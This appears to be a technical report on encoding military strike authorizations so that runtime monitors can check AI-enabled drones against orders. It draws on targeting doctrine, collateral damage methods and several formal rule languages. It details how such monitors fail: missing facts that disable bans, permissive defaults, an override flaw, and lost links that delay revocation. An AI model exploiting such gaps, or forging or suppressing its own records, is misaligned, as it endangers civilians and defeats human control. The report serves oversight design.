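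A site on the joint target list still needs approval before it can be struck. Part of the force, such as the air component, must nominate site 14 for attack during a particular period. The staff ranks it against other nominations, while specialists select a weapon and an aim point and estimate the collateral damage. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves a prioritised list for that period. In the invented order, the colonel is that officer. A monitor should rely on this approval and ignore the earlier listing, which may be months old.

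After approval, tasking assigns the work to a particular unit. For an air strike, the main record is the air tasking order, which normally covers one day of flying. It assigns missions, aircraft, targets and times in a standard message format with defined fields. The accompanying special instructions contain more prose, often including guidance on the ROE.

The tasking tends to omit some of the information in the target folder. The folder may record that the commander wants the radar destroyed to open a route for other aircraft, while the tasking contains only a target number, coordinates and a time. If the drone arrives to find the antenna gone and the building intact, the tasking alone may not show whether the strike still has a purpose. A monitor or an officer can use the BE number to trace the target back to the folder if the drone's network connection works.

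### Control measures on the map

Airspace control orders are among the easiest military orders to check by machine. They define blocks of airspace by type, boundary, altitude band and period of use. A monitor can check whether a drone's planned route enters a closed block, and whether its reported position is inside one during the flight.

Fire support coordination measures do the same for artillery, missiles and air attacks on the ground. In a free-fire area, forces may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established the area. They must still follow the law and their ROE, so a program must not treat the name as permission to attack whatever is inside. In a restrictive fire area, fires that exceed specified limits need coordination with the headquarters. A no-fire area prohibits both fires and their effects, except when the headquarters approves a mission or a force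 has to respond to an enemy attacking it from inside the area.

The prohibition includes effects, so the monitor must check more than the aim point. A bomb aimed 30 metres outside a no-fire area could throw fragments into it. The monitor needs data on how far the weapon's effects reach, and it can take some of this from the collateral damage estimate.

### Collateral damage estimates and who approves them

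The American estimation method uses tables that give a collateral effects radius for each weapon. Analysts use the radius to mark a hazard area around the target, then look for protected places inside it. If they find any, they consider changing the weapon, the fuze or the aim point. Any protected place still in the hazard area after these changes is a collateral concern.

The collateral damage analysis has five levels. Level 1 is an initial analysis, and Level 2 is a general analysis for precision-guided weapons. Level 3 covers the choice of weapon in more detail, Level 4 refines the analysis further, and Level 5 estimates casualties using tables of population density. The result is partly a number, but it depends on human judgment. At Level 5, for example, someone has to decide which civilians are voluntary human shields, because analysts leave them out of the count but include those whom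 the enemy has forced or tricked into shielding a target and those whose status is unknown.

The level can determine who may approve the strike. The operation's ROE and command guidance set these limits, and the last of the method's five basic questions is whether the decision must go to a higher command. Certain sensitive targets go through a separate review. If the rules allow the colonel to approve strikes only up to Level 3 and the estimate for site 14 reached Level 5, the colonel's approval would be invalid even though the signature was genuine. A monitor can detect this if it has the level and a table of each officer's limits.

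The estimate also applies only to the attack that the analysts examined. If the drone takes off with a larger bomb, the monitor should reject the old estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat most approach headings that come from the collateral damage method as recommendations, so a monitor that enforced every recorded heading would block strikes that the rules allow.

Software could check one condition in the 2015 instruction almost as written. The imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old when the force strikes, though the joint force commander or a designated representative may extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change to nearby protected places. The software would calculate the imagery's age and look for a waiver. But a 60-day-old photograph passes even if a family moved into the building last week, and a low estimate does not settle whether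 the expected harm is proportionate.

The method for estimating collateral damage fits explosives better than jamming or cyber operations. According to the instruction, no joint method existed for those operations, and the number of network links to another system may matter more than physical distance. Staff also had to enter protected computer networks and organisations on the no-strike list by hand. If the order for site 14 permitted only jamming, less of the authorization would exist as standard data.

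### Targets found during the operation

American doctrine uses the term deliberate targeting for strikes on planned targets. A monitor can check these strikes against the plan. Some are scheduled for a set time, while others remain on call until somebody requests them, so the time field in the encoded authorization is empty until the request arrives.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds or selects too late for the normal planning cycle. Crews and staff find the object, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, engage it and assess the result. The unlisted second radar near site 14 could be such a target.

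The colonel could have written a broader order that covered it, for example by also permitting attacks on any working enemy air-defence radar in the area, subject to approval from a duty officer. Instead of looking up a target number, the monitor would then have to establish that the object is a radar, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is working, and that the duty officer has approved this attack. Rule 30A in the Sanremo handbook likewise permits attacks on a class of objectives within an area. Such a permission may be short and precise, but determining whether a particular object belongs to the class still requires sensors and intelligence.

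The no-strike list is a partial safeguard. The American instruction requires forces to check every dynamic target against it. A match should normally stop the attack, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the target is lawful. The law protects a clinic because of its function, whether or not it is listed, and a clinic that opened yesterday is unlikely to be on the list.

Records also tend to contain less detail. In close air support, a controller with the ground troops typically reads the pilot a nine-line brief that includes the target's description, elevation and location and the position of friendly troops. The controller then clears the attack by voice. The brief has a fixed structure, but a monitor can use it only if the controller sends it digitally or software transcribes it correctly. A target record that the staff creates after the strike can help with an audit but not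 with a check before the strike.

Even with good records, much of the Sanremo checklist requires judgment. The user can often complete the first two steps, on authority and the target lists, by looking them up. In later steps, the user must judge whether the target contributes effectively to enemy military action, whether attacking it offers a definite advantage, whether another target would serve as well with less risk to civilians, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The final step permits the attack, with instructions to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change.

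### Which fields a program can read

A monitor would be easier to build if orders used one common format. The closest published standard is C2SIM, which the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization issued in 2020. It gives command systems, simulations and robotic systems a shared vocabulary for exchanging orders and reports. A C2SIM task can specify which unit should act, what it should do, where and when, and which object or unit it should affect. The agent and its monitor could receive the same message, which would avoid differences between separate translations of the order.

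C2SIM was built for tasking and simulation, however, and a valid message does not prove that the sender had authority to issue it. Developers would have to link each task to its approval, the ROE in force and the target lists. They can extend the standard's vocabulary, but someone would still have to decide how to express a condition such as "unless civilians are nearby".

The table assesses the main parts of an authorization for a strike on a fixed site.

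| Field | Form | What a program would find |
|---|---|---|
| Target identity | Structured | BE number, O-suffix, category code and name |
| Location | Structured | Coordinates and the method used to derive them |
| Effect | Partly structured | A coded action such as "destroy", often with limits in prose |
| Weapon limits | Partly structured | Weapon, fuze and aim point from the estimate, plus restrictions in the ROE |
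| Time | Structured | Time on target, or start and end times |
| Area | Structured | Boundaries and altitude bands |
| Approving authority | Partly structured | A name or post, with limits on delegation that may appear elsewhere |
| Purpose | Free text | The commander's intent and the rationale in the target folder |
| Conditions | Mostly free text | "Specified circumstances", with exceptions such as the age of imagery |

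Four of the nine fields are structured and three more are partly structured, which is a promising start for encoding. A program still may not be able to make most of the decision, because conditions often determine whether the other fields apply. For example, a strike on a radar can match the order's target, place and time exactly and still be unauthorised because the order required the radar to be transmitting and it had been silent for an hour.

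The ratings would be lower for other targets. A moving vehicle has no permanent location, and a computer network may have no useful geographic boundary. People are harder still, because an identity number helps little if the drone's camera cannot confirm who is in the building.

### American doctrine and policy in 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, so the steps described above may have changed since the 2018 edition. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon neither announced nor published it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

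A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" practice, in which people initiate actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it does not authorise any weapon.

Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their areas and for compliance with the law of war and the ROE.

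Under the doctrine, AI is also expected to compare data from several platforms to corroborate information about targets. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automation might help correct targeting problems, for instance by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

A separate policy on autonomy in weapons requires reviews to check that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That deadline passed by late September, and as of early October it is unclear whether the update has appeared. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) argued that the existing definitions needed an update and observed that people could not agree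 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The existing policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, already requires something close to an authorization check. Autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

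## Formal languages for encoding military authorizations

To reach a verdict from a target number, an area and a time window, a program needs rules for combining them, written in a language precise enough for it to give the same answer every time. Roboticists, naval engineers, logicians and lawyers have each proposed such languages, which differ most in how they handle permissions, exceptions and rules that contradict each other.

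### Why "not forbidden" differs from "permitted"

The simplest encoding is a list of bans. The monitor compares each proposed action with the list and allows anything that matches no entry. Suppose the drone proposes to destroy the second radar near site 14 at 03:00. The radar is inside the named area and not on the no-strike list, the time is within the window, and no other ban applies. The monitor would allow the strike even though no officer approved it.

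Logicians call an action weakly permitted if no rule bans it and strongly permitted if a rule grants permission for it. A monitor that accepts weak permission allows an action unless a ban applies, while one that requires strong permission allows it only if a rule grants it and no overriding ban applies. The difference matters most for actions the drafters never considered, some of which an AI agent may well propose as it searches for ways to complete its mission.

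The second test is the safer default for the use of force. If a drafter forgets a permission, the usual result is a delay while somebody asks an officer, whereas a forgotten ban may lead the agent to destroy something that nobody chose to attack. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan concede that a rule allowing whatever is not forbidden could conceivably be adequate for lethal force. They nevertheless write that "permissibility alone is inadequate" and require the mission's rules to define exactly which lethal acts are acceptable, because this makes it easier to establish who is responsible for them.

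A forgotten permission can also get people killed, for example if the brigade is under fire and the monitor blocks its drone from shooting back. A force that requires explicit permission therefore has to encode self-defence as a standing permission that no mission order can remove. It would also have to write out the general permissions that American units now take for granted, such as the use of ordinary weapons. Few people would want to write out permissions for every turn, climb and photograph, so a monitor can reasonably use a list of bans for routine flying and require explicit permission for weapons, jamming and the release of data.

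### The ethical governor

In 2009 a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, built a prototype called the ethical governor. It sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons and reviews every lethal action the software proposes. The name comes from the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within its limits.

The governor stores each rule as a record with a type, an origin, a plain description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. One of the prototype's rules, slightly shortened, reads:

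```
Type:       prohibition
Origin:     laws of war
Activity:   active
Condition:  TargetDiscriminated AND
            TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The design stores rules from the law of war in a long-term memory, where two people must authorise any change, and rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term memory. Before each decision, another part of the program converts sensor data and mission information into statements such as "target within kill zone", and the governor tests the rules against them.

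The rules are of two types, prohibitions and obligations. If the active prohibitions are *f*₁ to *f*ₘ and the active obligations are *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the governor lets a lethal action proceed to the next stage only if

(not *f*₁ and … and not *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or … or *o*ₙ).

One true prohibition blocks the action, however many obligations support it. Even when no prohibition is true, the action requires at least one true obligation. The second radar would therefore be safe from attack unless a mission rule covered it.

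This design meets the need for explicit authority, but it has no word for "may", so it has to express permission as obligation. The rule that allows an attack on a convoy is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". A colonel has no exact way to permit an attack on site 14 while leaving the drone free to hold fire. Exceptions are also awkward, because no obligation can outrank a prohibition. The drafter has to write the exception into the prohibition, for example as "InNoFireArea AND NOT HeadquartersApproved".

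When an action fails the test, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot does not fire and continues its mission. The governor also reports which rules blocked the action to the planning software, so that it can look for an alternative, and the design calls for notifying the operator. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the robot holds fire and requests that friendly forces take the person prisoner. This rule would protect the garrison at site 14 if the sensors detected the surrender.

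An action that passes goes on to a proportionality stage, where the software tries different weapons and release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the option expected to do the least collateral damage. A table sets the acceptable damage for each level of military necessity, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. The laboratory made up the table's values and the weapon data to test the software.

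The published demonstration consists of two simulated missions. The researchers set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain. In one, enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside an approved kill zone. The governor blocked the attack under the cultural landmark rule and reported the reason. In the other, a convoy stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and allowed the attack although the people in the taxi might die.

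The demonstration shows that the program applied its rules as written. It provides little evidence of how the program would perform on a real battlefield, because the researchers assumed that a robot would eventually identify targets accurately and report how certain it was. The taxi example also shows how much a moral decision can depend on a small table. If the drafter had rated the convoy's importance at level 1 instead of level 2, the governor would have blocked the same attack.

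### Accepting responsibility before launch

The same laboratory designed a companion program, the responsibility advisor, to make sure a named person knowingly accepts the rules before a mission. Arkin and colleagues had implemented part of the program when they described it. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, which the program verifies. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved.

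Next, the program displays the mission's obligations to use force one at a time, in plain language, and the operator must accept each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, along with relevant past cases. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code also bear responsibility.

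In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user and went through two missions based on real events. One, the cemetery case, came from a 2006 news report about a gathering of Taliban that American forces had declined to bomb. The other came from a video in which a helicopter crew followed instructions to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases. The test did not examine whether operators read such screens carefully or follow the law more closely afterwards, which the researchers left to later experiments.

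The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. To fire against the governor's advice, two authorized people must send separate coded messages, and the system reports the event to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can only err by not firing.

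Their logic for combining the two signals can turn an order to stop into permission to fire. The final permission is the "exclusive or" of the governor's setting and the operator's override, so an override always reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator stops an approved strike, and an ambulance then arrives and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the formula reverses that setting too and gives permission to fire. The two-person requirement should catch this, but separate signals for "stop" and "fire anyway" would avoid the problem altogether.

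### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission ontology

The governor can block an action, but other software chooses what to do next. Engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon encode that choice in the order itself. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), a mission is a chart of goals connected by arrows. The chart replaces the orders that a ship's captain gives the crew, while other software handles steering and searching.

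Planners write the mission chart in a structured language for autonomous vehicles. Software can translate one mission file into several programming languages for the vehicle, and into web pages and maps for people. What the commander reads and what the vehicle runs come from the same file, which removes one opportunity for mistranslation.

Every goal has three possible exits: success, failure and constraint. An invented goal for the radar strike might look like this:

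```
Goal 3:         confirm that the radar at site 14 is working
Constraints:    stay inside the named area
                finish by 04:00
                have the colonel's approval on file
On success:     Goal 4, release the weapon
On failure:     Goal 6, return to base
On constraint:  Goal 5, hold fire and consult the commander
```

The vehicle takes the failure exit only when it cannot recover from a failure. If cloud hides the radar for five minutes, the goal is still in progress and the drone keeps looking. If the camera breaks, the drone takes the failure exit. If it is about to leave the area, or finds that the approval is missing, it takes the constraint exit, even though all its equipment works. Brutzman and colleagues separate the two exits because the right reaction often differs. A drone with a broken camera should probably go home, while one without an approval may only need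 to ask for it.

To check a mission before launch, the engineers translate it into an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. The ontology records which goals a vehicle "can execute" and which constraints it "can identify", meaning that it can recognise when it is about to break them. Software can then test whether the assigned vehicles can execute the mission's goals, and whether any path through the chart would let a vehicle break a constraint. It can also confirm that at least one path might succeed, which catches orders too restrictive to carry out.

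These proofs depend on what people have entered. If a planner wrongly records that the drone can identify ambulances, the proof still succeeds. The model also records that a constraint exists, but the exact conditions for violating it are written elsewhere, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. "Stay inside the named area" is therefore only a label until somebody connects it to a boundary and a position sensor.

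The ontology language, OWL, also has two features that could cause serious errors with authorizations. It assumes that the database may be incomplete, so if a rule requires every strike to have an approval and the record contains none, OWL may infer that an approval exists somewhere, when the monitor should detect that it is missing. OWL also allows one thing to have several names, so if a strike may have only one target and the record lists two, OWL may infer that they are the same object. Brutzman and colleagues report both kinds of unexpected inference in general terms, and were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid them.

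The paper compares the design with alternatives but includes no trial of it. The paper also assumes that the people who wrote the mission plan have already resolved any contradictory orders.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Military rules contradict each other on purpose. For example, a general rule bans fire into an area, while a specific one allows a particular mission there. Defeasible deontic logic was made for rules like these. It is "deontic" because it deals with duties and permissions, and "defeasible" because one rule can override another.

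Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, define a set of laws in this logic as three things: facts, rules and a priority relation that states which rule wins when two conflict. Suppose that site 14 lay inside a no-fire area. A simplified encoding would be:

```
r1:  in_no_fire_area        =>  forbidden to fire
r2:  headquarters_approved  =>  permitted to fire
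r3:  crew_surrendered       =>  forbidden to fire
Priority:  r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

If the only fact is that the target is in the no-fire area, *r*1 applies and the drone may not fire. When headquarters approves the mission, *r*2 applies too. The two rules conflict, but *r*2 has priority, so the drone may fire. If the crew then surrenders, *r*3 defeats *r*2 and the ban returns. Nobody has to rewrite *r*1. Unlike ordinary logic, these rules let a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, which is also how people read orders.

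To require explicit permission for every strike, the drafter can remove the condition from *r*1 so that it forbids all fire everywhere. Each strike then needs a permission that outranks *r*1. The logic also has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow when their conditions hold. The drafter could make the ban on attacking people who have surrendered a strict rule, so that no permission added later could outrank it.

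Drafters need to account for missing facts. If nobody has recorded an approval, *r*2 does not apply and the drone holds fire, which is safe. But if nobody has recorded a surrender, *r*3 does not apply and the drone may fire, even if nobody has checked for a surrender. A drafter could instead make *r*2 depend on a recent observation that found no sign of surrender, and have the monitor return "undetermined" if there is no such observation.

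Waldner and colleagues tested the logic on a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. A general rule banned the cube from the centre cell, but a green sign gave permission that outranked the ban. To earn the green sign, the robot had to bring the cube to a check-in cell without crossing the centre. The robot used a camera and a learned model that predicted where each push would leave the cube.

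Over 400 runs, the robot that followed the rules kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as a robot without them. The rules changed its behaviour as intended. When it had the chance to enter the centre, it did so on 7.4% of decisions while entry was banned and 53.5% while entry was permitted. But following the rules also made it less likely to complete its task, which it did in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the other robot.

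Perception errors caused most of the violations. When the program had the cube's true position, compliance rose to 93%. With the camera, the program often reasoned correctly from a false fact. In 68 of the 129 cases where it ordered the cube out of the centre, the cube was not there. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push, so it is unlikely to be too slow for a monitor.

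Even a simple ban had several meanings. The cube could count as "in" a cell when its centre was inside or when any part of it was, and the ban could apply to its whole path or only to where it came to rest. For the same runs, compliance with the ban on the centre cell ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%, depending on the meaning used. A no-fire area, which prohibits effects as well as fires, has the same ambiguity. Whoever writes the rule should state which meaning applies, because otherwise a programmer will choose one.

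In a further test, the researchers changed the rules during the run by withdrawing the green sign and telling the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there with permission. In 114 of the 152, the robot had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step, because a separate rule specified how to recover from a violation. An authorization that can be withdrawn needs a rule of this kind, for example one that specifies whether a drone already on its attack run should turn away.

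### SLEEC rules

Priority relations can be hard for officers to follow once a rule set has dozens of entries. SLEEC rules, whose name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, are closer to ordinary English and fix priority by the order of the lines. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use them to control a care robot for patients with diabetes. The same no-fire area could look like this in their grammar:

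```
IF      a strike into the no-fire area is proposed
THEN    block the command
UNLESS  headquarters has approved the mission
        IN WHICH CASE pass the command to the weapon
UNLESS  the crew has surrendered
        IN WHICH CASE block the command AND notify the operator
```

The program reads the exceptions from top to bottom and applies the last one that is true. If headquarters has approved the mission but the crew has surrendered, the monitor blocks the strike because the surrender exception comes last. Swapping the two exceptions would reverse the result, and a tired staff officer could easily overlook the mistake. In one of the care robot's rules, the exception for a patient with physical problems comes last so that it overrides the instruction to encourage more exercise.

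The grammar can delay an action, set a deadline with a fallback, or limit a rule to a setting such as mealtimes. A military version could use the same features for a strike window. But the grammar contains only obligations, so it cannot state that a drone may fire. The example avoids this problem by putting the obligation on the monitor, which must pass on a fire command if the drone sends one, while the drone remains free not to send it.

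Separate software enforces the rules by monitoring the robot, evaluating the rules as conditions change and correcting the robot's behaviour. People can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules, asked outside experts to comment on them, and tested the system in simulation and on a real robot. They report that the system kept the robot within the rules and added negligible delay. A rehabilitation centre is a much easier setting than a battlefield, because nobody there is trying to deceive the robot's sensors.

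The order of the lines settles conflicts only within one rule. If a second rule required the monitor to pass on all commands during an enemy attack, the layout would not show which rule takes precedence. Drafters would have to look for such contradictions beforehand, and other researchers have developed methods for checking that SLEEC rules are consistent.

### Signed mission plans

Even perfectly written rules may have been issued by someone without the authority to issue them, or a commander may have since cancelled them. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a design that concentrates on these problems, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It treats a mission plan as a legal document that people sign and software executes.

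A planner writes the plan in the usual format of an operation order, then pairs paragraphs with clauses for the software. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. An invented clause for site 14 could read:

```
Paragraph:  The drone may attack site 14 inside the named
            area between 02:00 and 04:00.
Condition:  target is 14, and position is inside the area,
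            and time is between 02:00 and 04:00
Act:        permit weapon release
Notice:     report each release to the colonel
```

The plan's required approval also serves as its digital signature, and the system records who approved which version. Before each action, a component on the drone called the legal interlock checks the action against the clauses, then allows it, denies it or escalates it to a named person. If somebody changes a coordinate after the colonel has signed, the signature no longer matches, but it is still valid if the coordinate was already wrong at signing.

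An officer may delegate authority to a system, such as one drone in a swarm, but cannot pass on more authority than the officer has. A drone authorised to jam radars could not authorise another to bomb them. In a coalition, both countries' interlocks would apply each country's restrictions to a joint action.

When an attack needs several officers' approval, each officer's interlock contributes one part of a digital credential, and the weapon becomes available only once enough parts are present. The approvals are not fully independent if the officers rely on the same information. For example, a commander and a lawyer who look at the same mislabelled photograph can both approve the same mistake. According to the paper, the system records an approval given without proper thought but cannot prevent it.

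### Withdrawing an authorization

In AULA, a plan can lose its authority because it expires, somebody breaks one of its terms or the responsible officer withdraws it. An unauthorised update to the AI model can also trigger revocation, since the model in use would no longer be the one lawyers reviewed. The central system sends the revocation to the drone's interlock, which then blocks further actions under the plan. Any authority the drone had passed on to other systems also ends.

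A revocation takes effect only when the drone receives it. Suppose the drone loses contact at 02:10 and the colonel cancels the strike at 02:20. If the authorization on board is valid until 04:00, the drone could still attack site 14 at any time in the next hour and 40 minutes, and its interlock would allow it. The colonel could shorten this period by making the authorization expire 15 minutes after the last contact, at 02:25. But the enemy could then stop any strike by jamming the radio for 15 minutes. AULA lets commanders set such limits before launch and does not recommend a length.

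The drone also needs instructions for what to do once its authority ends. A hardware lock on the weapon is simple enough, but the aircraft still has to fly somewhere and land. The constraint exit in the Naval Postgraduate School's charts would work here because it leads to a planned alternative.

AULA has no results to support it yet. Simulations comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without it were still running when the paper appeared. The paper's example is a fictional rescue drone that checks each manoeuvre against clauses stored on board and reports back when the radio link returns. The paper describes AULA's promises to prevent certain failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks, such as an interlock forging or suppressing its own records, or a malicious operator running the central system.

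The paper also leaves the commander and the legal officer to decide whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A language model may inform their judgment but not replace it, and the weapon still needs the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

### Choosing between the languages

The table compares the five designs on the points that matter most for monitoring the use of force. It omits temporal and spatial logics, which add precise operators for time and place and appear mainly in simulation studies.

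| Language | How it expresses permission | Who maintains it | What happens when rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Only as a duty to fire | Lawyers and programmers for the law; ROE drafters and translators for each mission | Any active prohibition wins |
| Mission ontology | As a constraint, such as an approval on file | Mission planners, plus engineers who record what each vehicle can do | Planners must resolve conflicts beforehand |
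| Defeasible deontic logic | Directly | Legal experts and logicians, who also set priorities | The rule with priority wins; ties need a further rule |
| SLEEC | Only as an instruction to the monitor | Subject experts and engineers | The last true exception wins within a rule |
| AULA | As a clause that permits an act | Planners, approving officers and legal officers, plus whoever runs the central system | The narrower authority wins under delegation; unresolved cases go to a named person |

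Defeasible deontic logic fits the content of rules of engagement best, because it can state permissions explicitly and give a specific exception priority over a general ban. It has no built-in way to establish that a colonel signed an order or that the order is still in force. AULA was designed to establish both, but its paper gives less detail on how to rank contradictory clauses. A practical system could put rules written in the logic inside a signed plan and use a mission chart to decide what a drone does after a refusal.

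Keeping the encoded rules up to date may prove harder than choosing the language. The law changes slowly, but mission rules can change several times a day, and each change needs someone who understands both the order and the code. Arkin and colleagues note that badly worded or badly communicated rules of engagement have contributed to unnecessary deaths among soldiers. Translating the rules into code adds another chance of error. SLEEC rules and AULA's paired paragraphs have an advantage because an officer can compare the order with its encoding without learning symbolic logic, though neither paper includes a test of whether officers would find the mistakes.

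When two rules tie, the monitor can either stop the machine or ask an officer. Waldner and colleagues gave their robot two contradictory duties, to be in the centre cell and to stay out of it, and a further rule then forbade it to move. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm on a table, but a drone cannot stop in mid-air, and holding fire while an enemy battery shells the brigade is also dangerous. The drafters therefore need to decide in advance which conflicts the monitor should refer to an officer and what the drone does while it waits.

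## A worked example of checking actions against an order

The order below is invented and short enough to check by hand. It governs one drone that carries bombs and jamming equipment.

```
VERSION 1, signed by the brigade commander at 23:00
A1  Destroy radar site T1, inside area K, 02:00 to 06:00.
    Required first: imagery showing that the radar is still
    there, no more than 10 minutes old at release.
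A2  Jam radio relay T2, inside area K, 02:00 to 06:00.
A3  Send imagery to the brigade intelligence cell.
A4  Fire in self-defence, if the drone reports a threat
    and the threat is real.
P1  No strike point within 500 m of clinic N1.

VERSION 2, signed by the brigade commander at 04:30
    Withdraw A1. Everything else stands.
```

A1 to A4 are permissions, and P1 is a prohibition. A3 and A4 apply at any place and time during the mission. The monitor rejects any action the order does not permit. The US government's security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, set the same default for network traffic: "deny all, permit by exception". Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, add that people soon notice when an action is wrongly refused, but may not notice in normal use when one is wrongly allowed.

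### The check as a formula

An action *a*, proposed at time *t*, is authorised if the whole of this expression is true:

```
(for some authorization p:
     in_force(p, t)
     AND matches(p, a, t)      target, effect, place and time
     AND empowered(p)          the issuer could grant p
     AND steps_done(p, t))     required earlier steps
AND
(for every prohibition q:
     NOT applies(q, a, t))
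```

The first clause is true if the latest version of the order still contains the authorization. For the second, the monitor compares the fields, using the recipient in place of the target for a file transfer. For the third, it looks up the issuer in a table of officers' powers, so a captain who may only approve jamming could not make A1 valid by signing it. For the fourth, it searches the mission log for the recent imagery that A1 requires.

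One authorization has to satisfy all four clauses by itself. A program that instead checked the action against separate lists of all permitted targets and all permitted effects would allow the drone to bomb the relay, because T2 is on the first list and "destroy" is on the second.

Each clause can be true, false or unknown. When AND joins several clauses, the result is false if any of them is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise. "For some" is true if at least one authorization fits, unknown if none fits but at least one might, and false otherwise. The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a language for computer access rules from the standards body OASIS, combines its tests in the same way.

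A true result gives the verdict "authorised", and a false one gives "not authorised". An unknown result gives "undetermined", and the action goes to a person. One false clause makes an AND false, so the monitor can often reach a verdict even when facts are missing. If the drone proposes bombing T2 and nobody knows how far the strike point is from the clinic, the verdict is still "not authorised", because no authorization permits that effect.

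XACML has four answers instead of three: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. NotApplicable means that no rule matches the request, and OASIS strongly recommends adding a rule that turns it into Deny. Some web servers treat it as Permit, which is dangerous if the same thing can be written in several ways. A ban on striking "N1" would not match a request in which the clinic was written as "N-1", and the strike would go ahead. The draft successor to XACML, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the same four answers.

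### When the verdict is "undetermined"

Research on runtime verification (checking a system while it runs) defines "undetermined" more exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that checks a rule against every course of events compatible with its observations. It returns "true" if the rule holds in all of them, "false" if it fails in all of them, and a question mark otherwise.

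Suppose, for the clinic rule, that the drone's coordinates for a strike point could be wrong by up to 30 metres. If the measured distance to N1 is 560 metres, the true distance is between 530 and 590, so P1 does not apply. If the measurement is 420 metres, the true distance is at most 450, so P1 certainly applies. If the measurement is 510 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 480 to 540, so the monitor should return "undetermined" even though 510 is more than 500.

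In XACML, a missing fact can stop a prohibition from applying, as with the unrecorded surrender in defeasible deontic logic. Unless the rule's writer chooses otherwise, XACML treats the missing fact as an empty set, and a match against an empty set is false. So if the distance to N1 is unknown, P1 does not apply and the strike proceeds. OASIS gives a civilian example, in which a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk also admits anyone whose credit record is unavailable.

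XACML has a setting that makes a missing fact return Indeterminate. Under its "deny-overrides" method of combining rules, the answer cannot be Permit if a prohibition returns Indeterminate, as the formula above also requires. Another method, "deny-unless-permit", never returns Indeterminate, but it would be dangerous here because a single Permit outweighs every other result. A1 would then authorise a strike on T1 even if the distance to the clinic were unknown or known to be too short.

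Some rules concern the order of events, and a monitor may be unable to judge them only because the mission is not over. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use the rule that nothing bad may happen before a start-up function has run. Under a similar rule in A1, the drone may not release a weapon on T1 until it has imagery of the radar. At 02:30 the log contains neither event, so the drone might still obey the rule or break it. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would give a misleading answer in such cases, and they add a third answer, "inconclusive". Their *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* divides that answer into runs that will possibly break the rule and runs that will possibly conform.

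Nobody needs to wake an officer at 02:30, because the drone has not proposed anything. If it proposes releasing a bomb before it has the imagery, the log shows that the step is missing, so the clause is false and the monitor can send the drone back to get the imagery. The clause is unknown only if the monitor cannot read the log.

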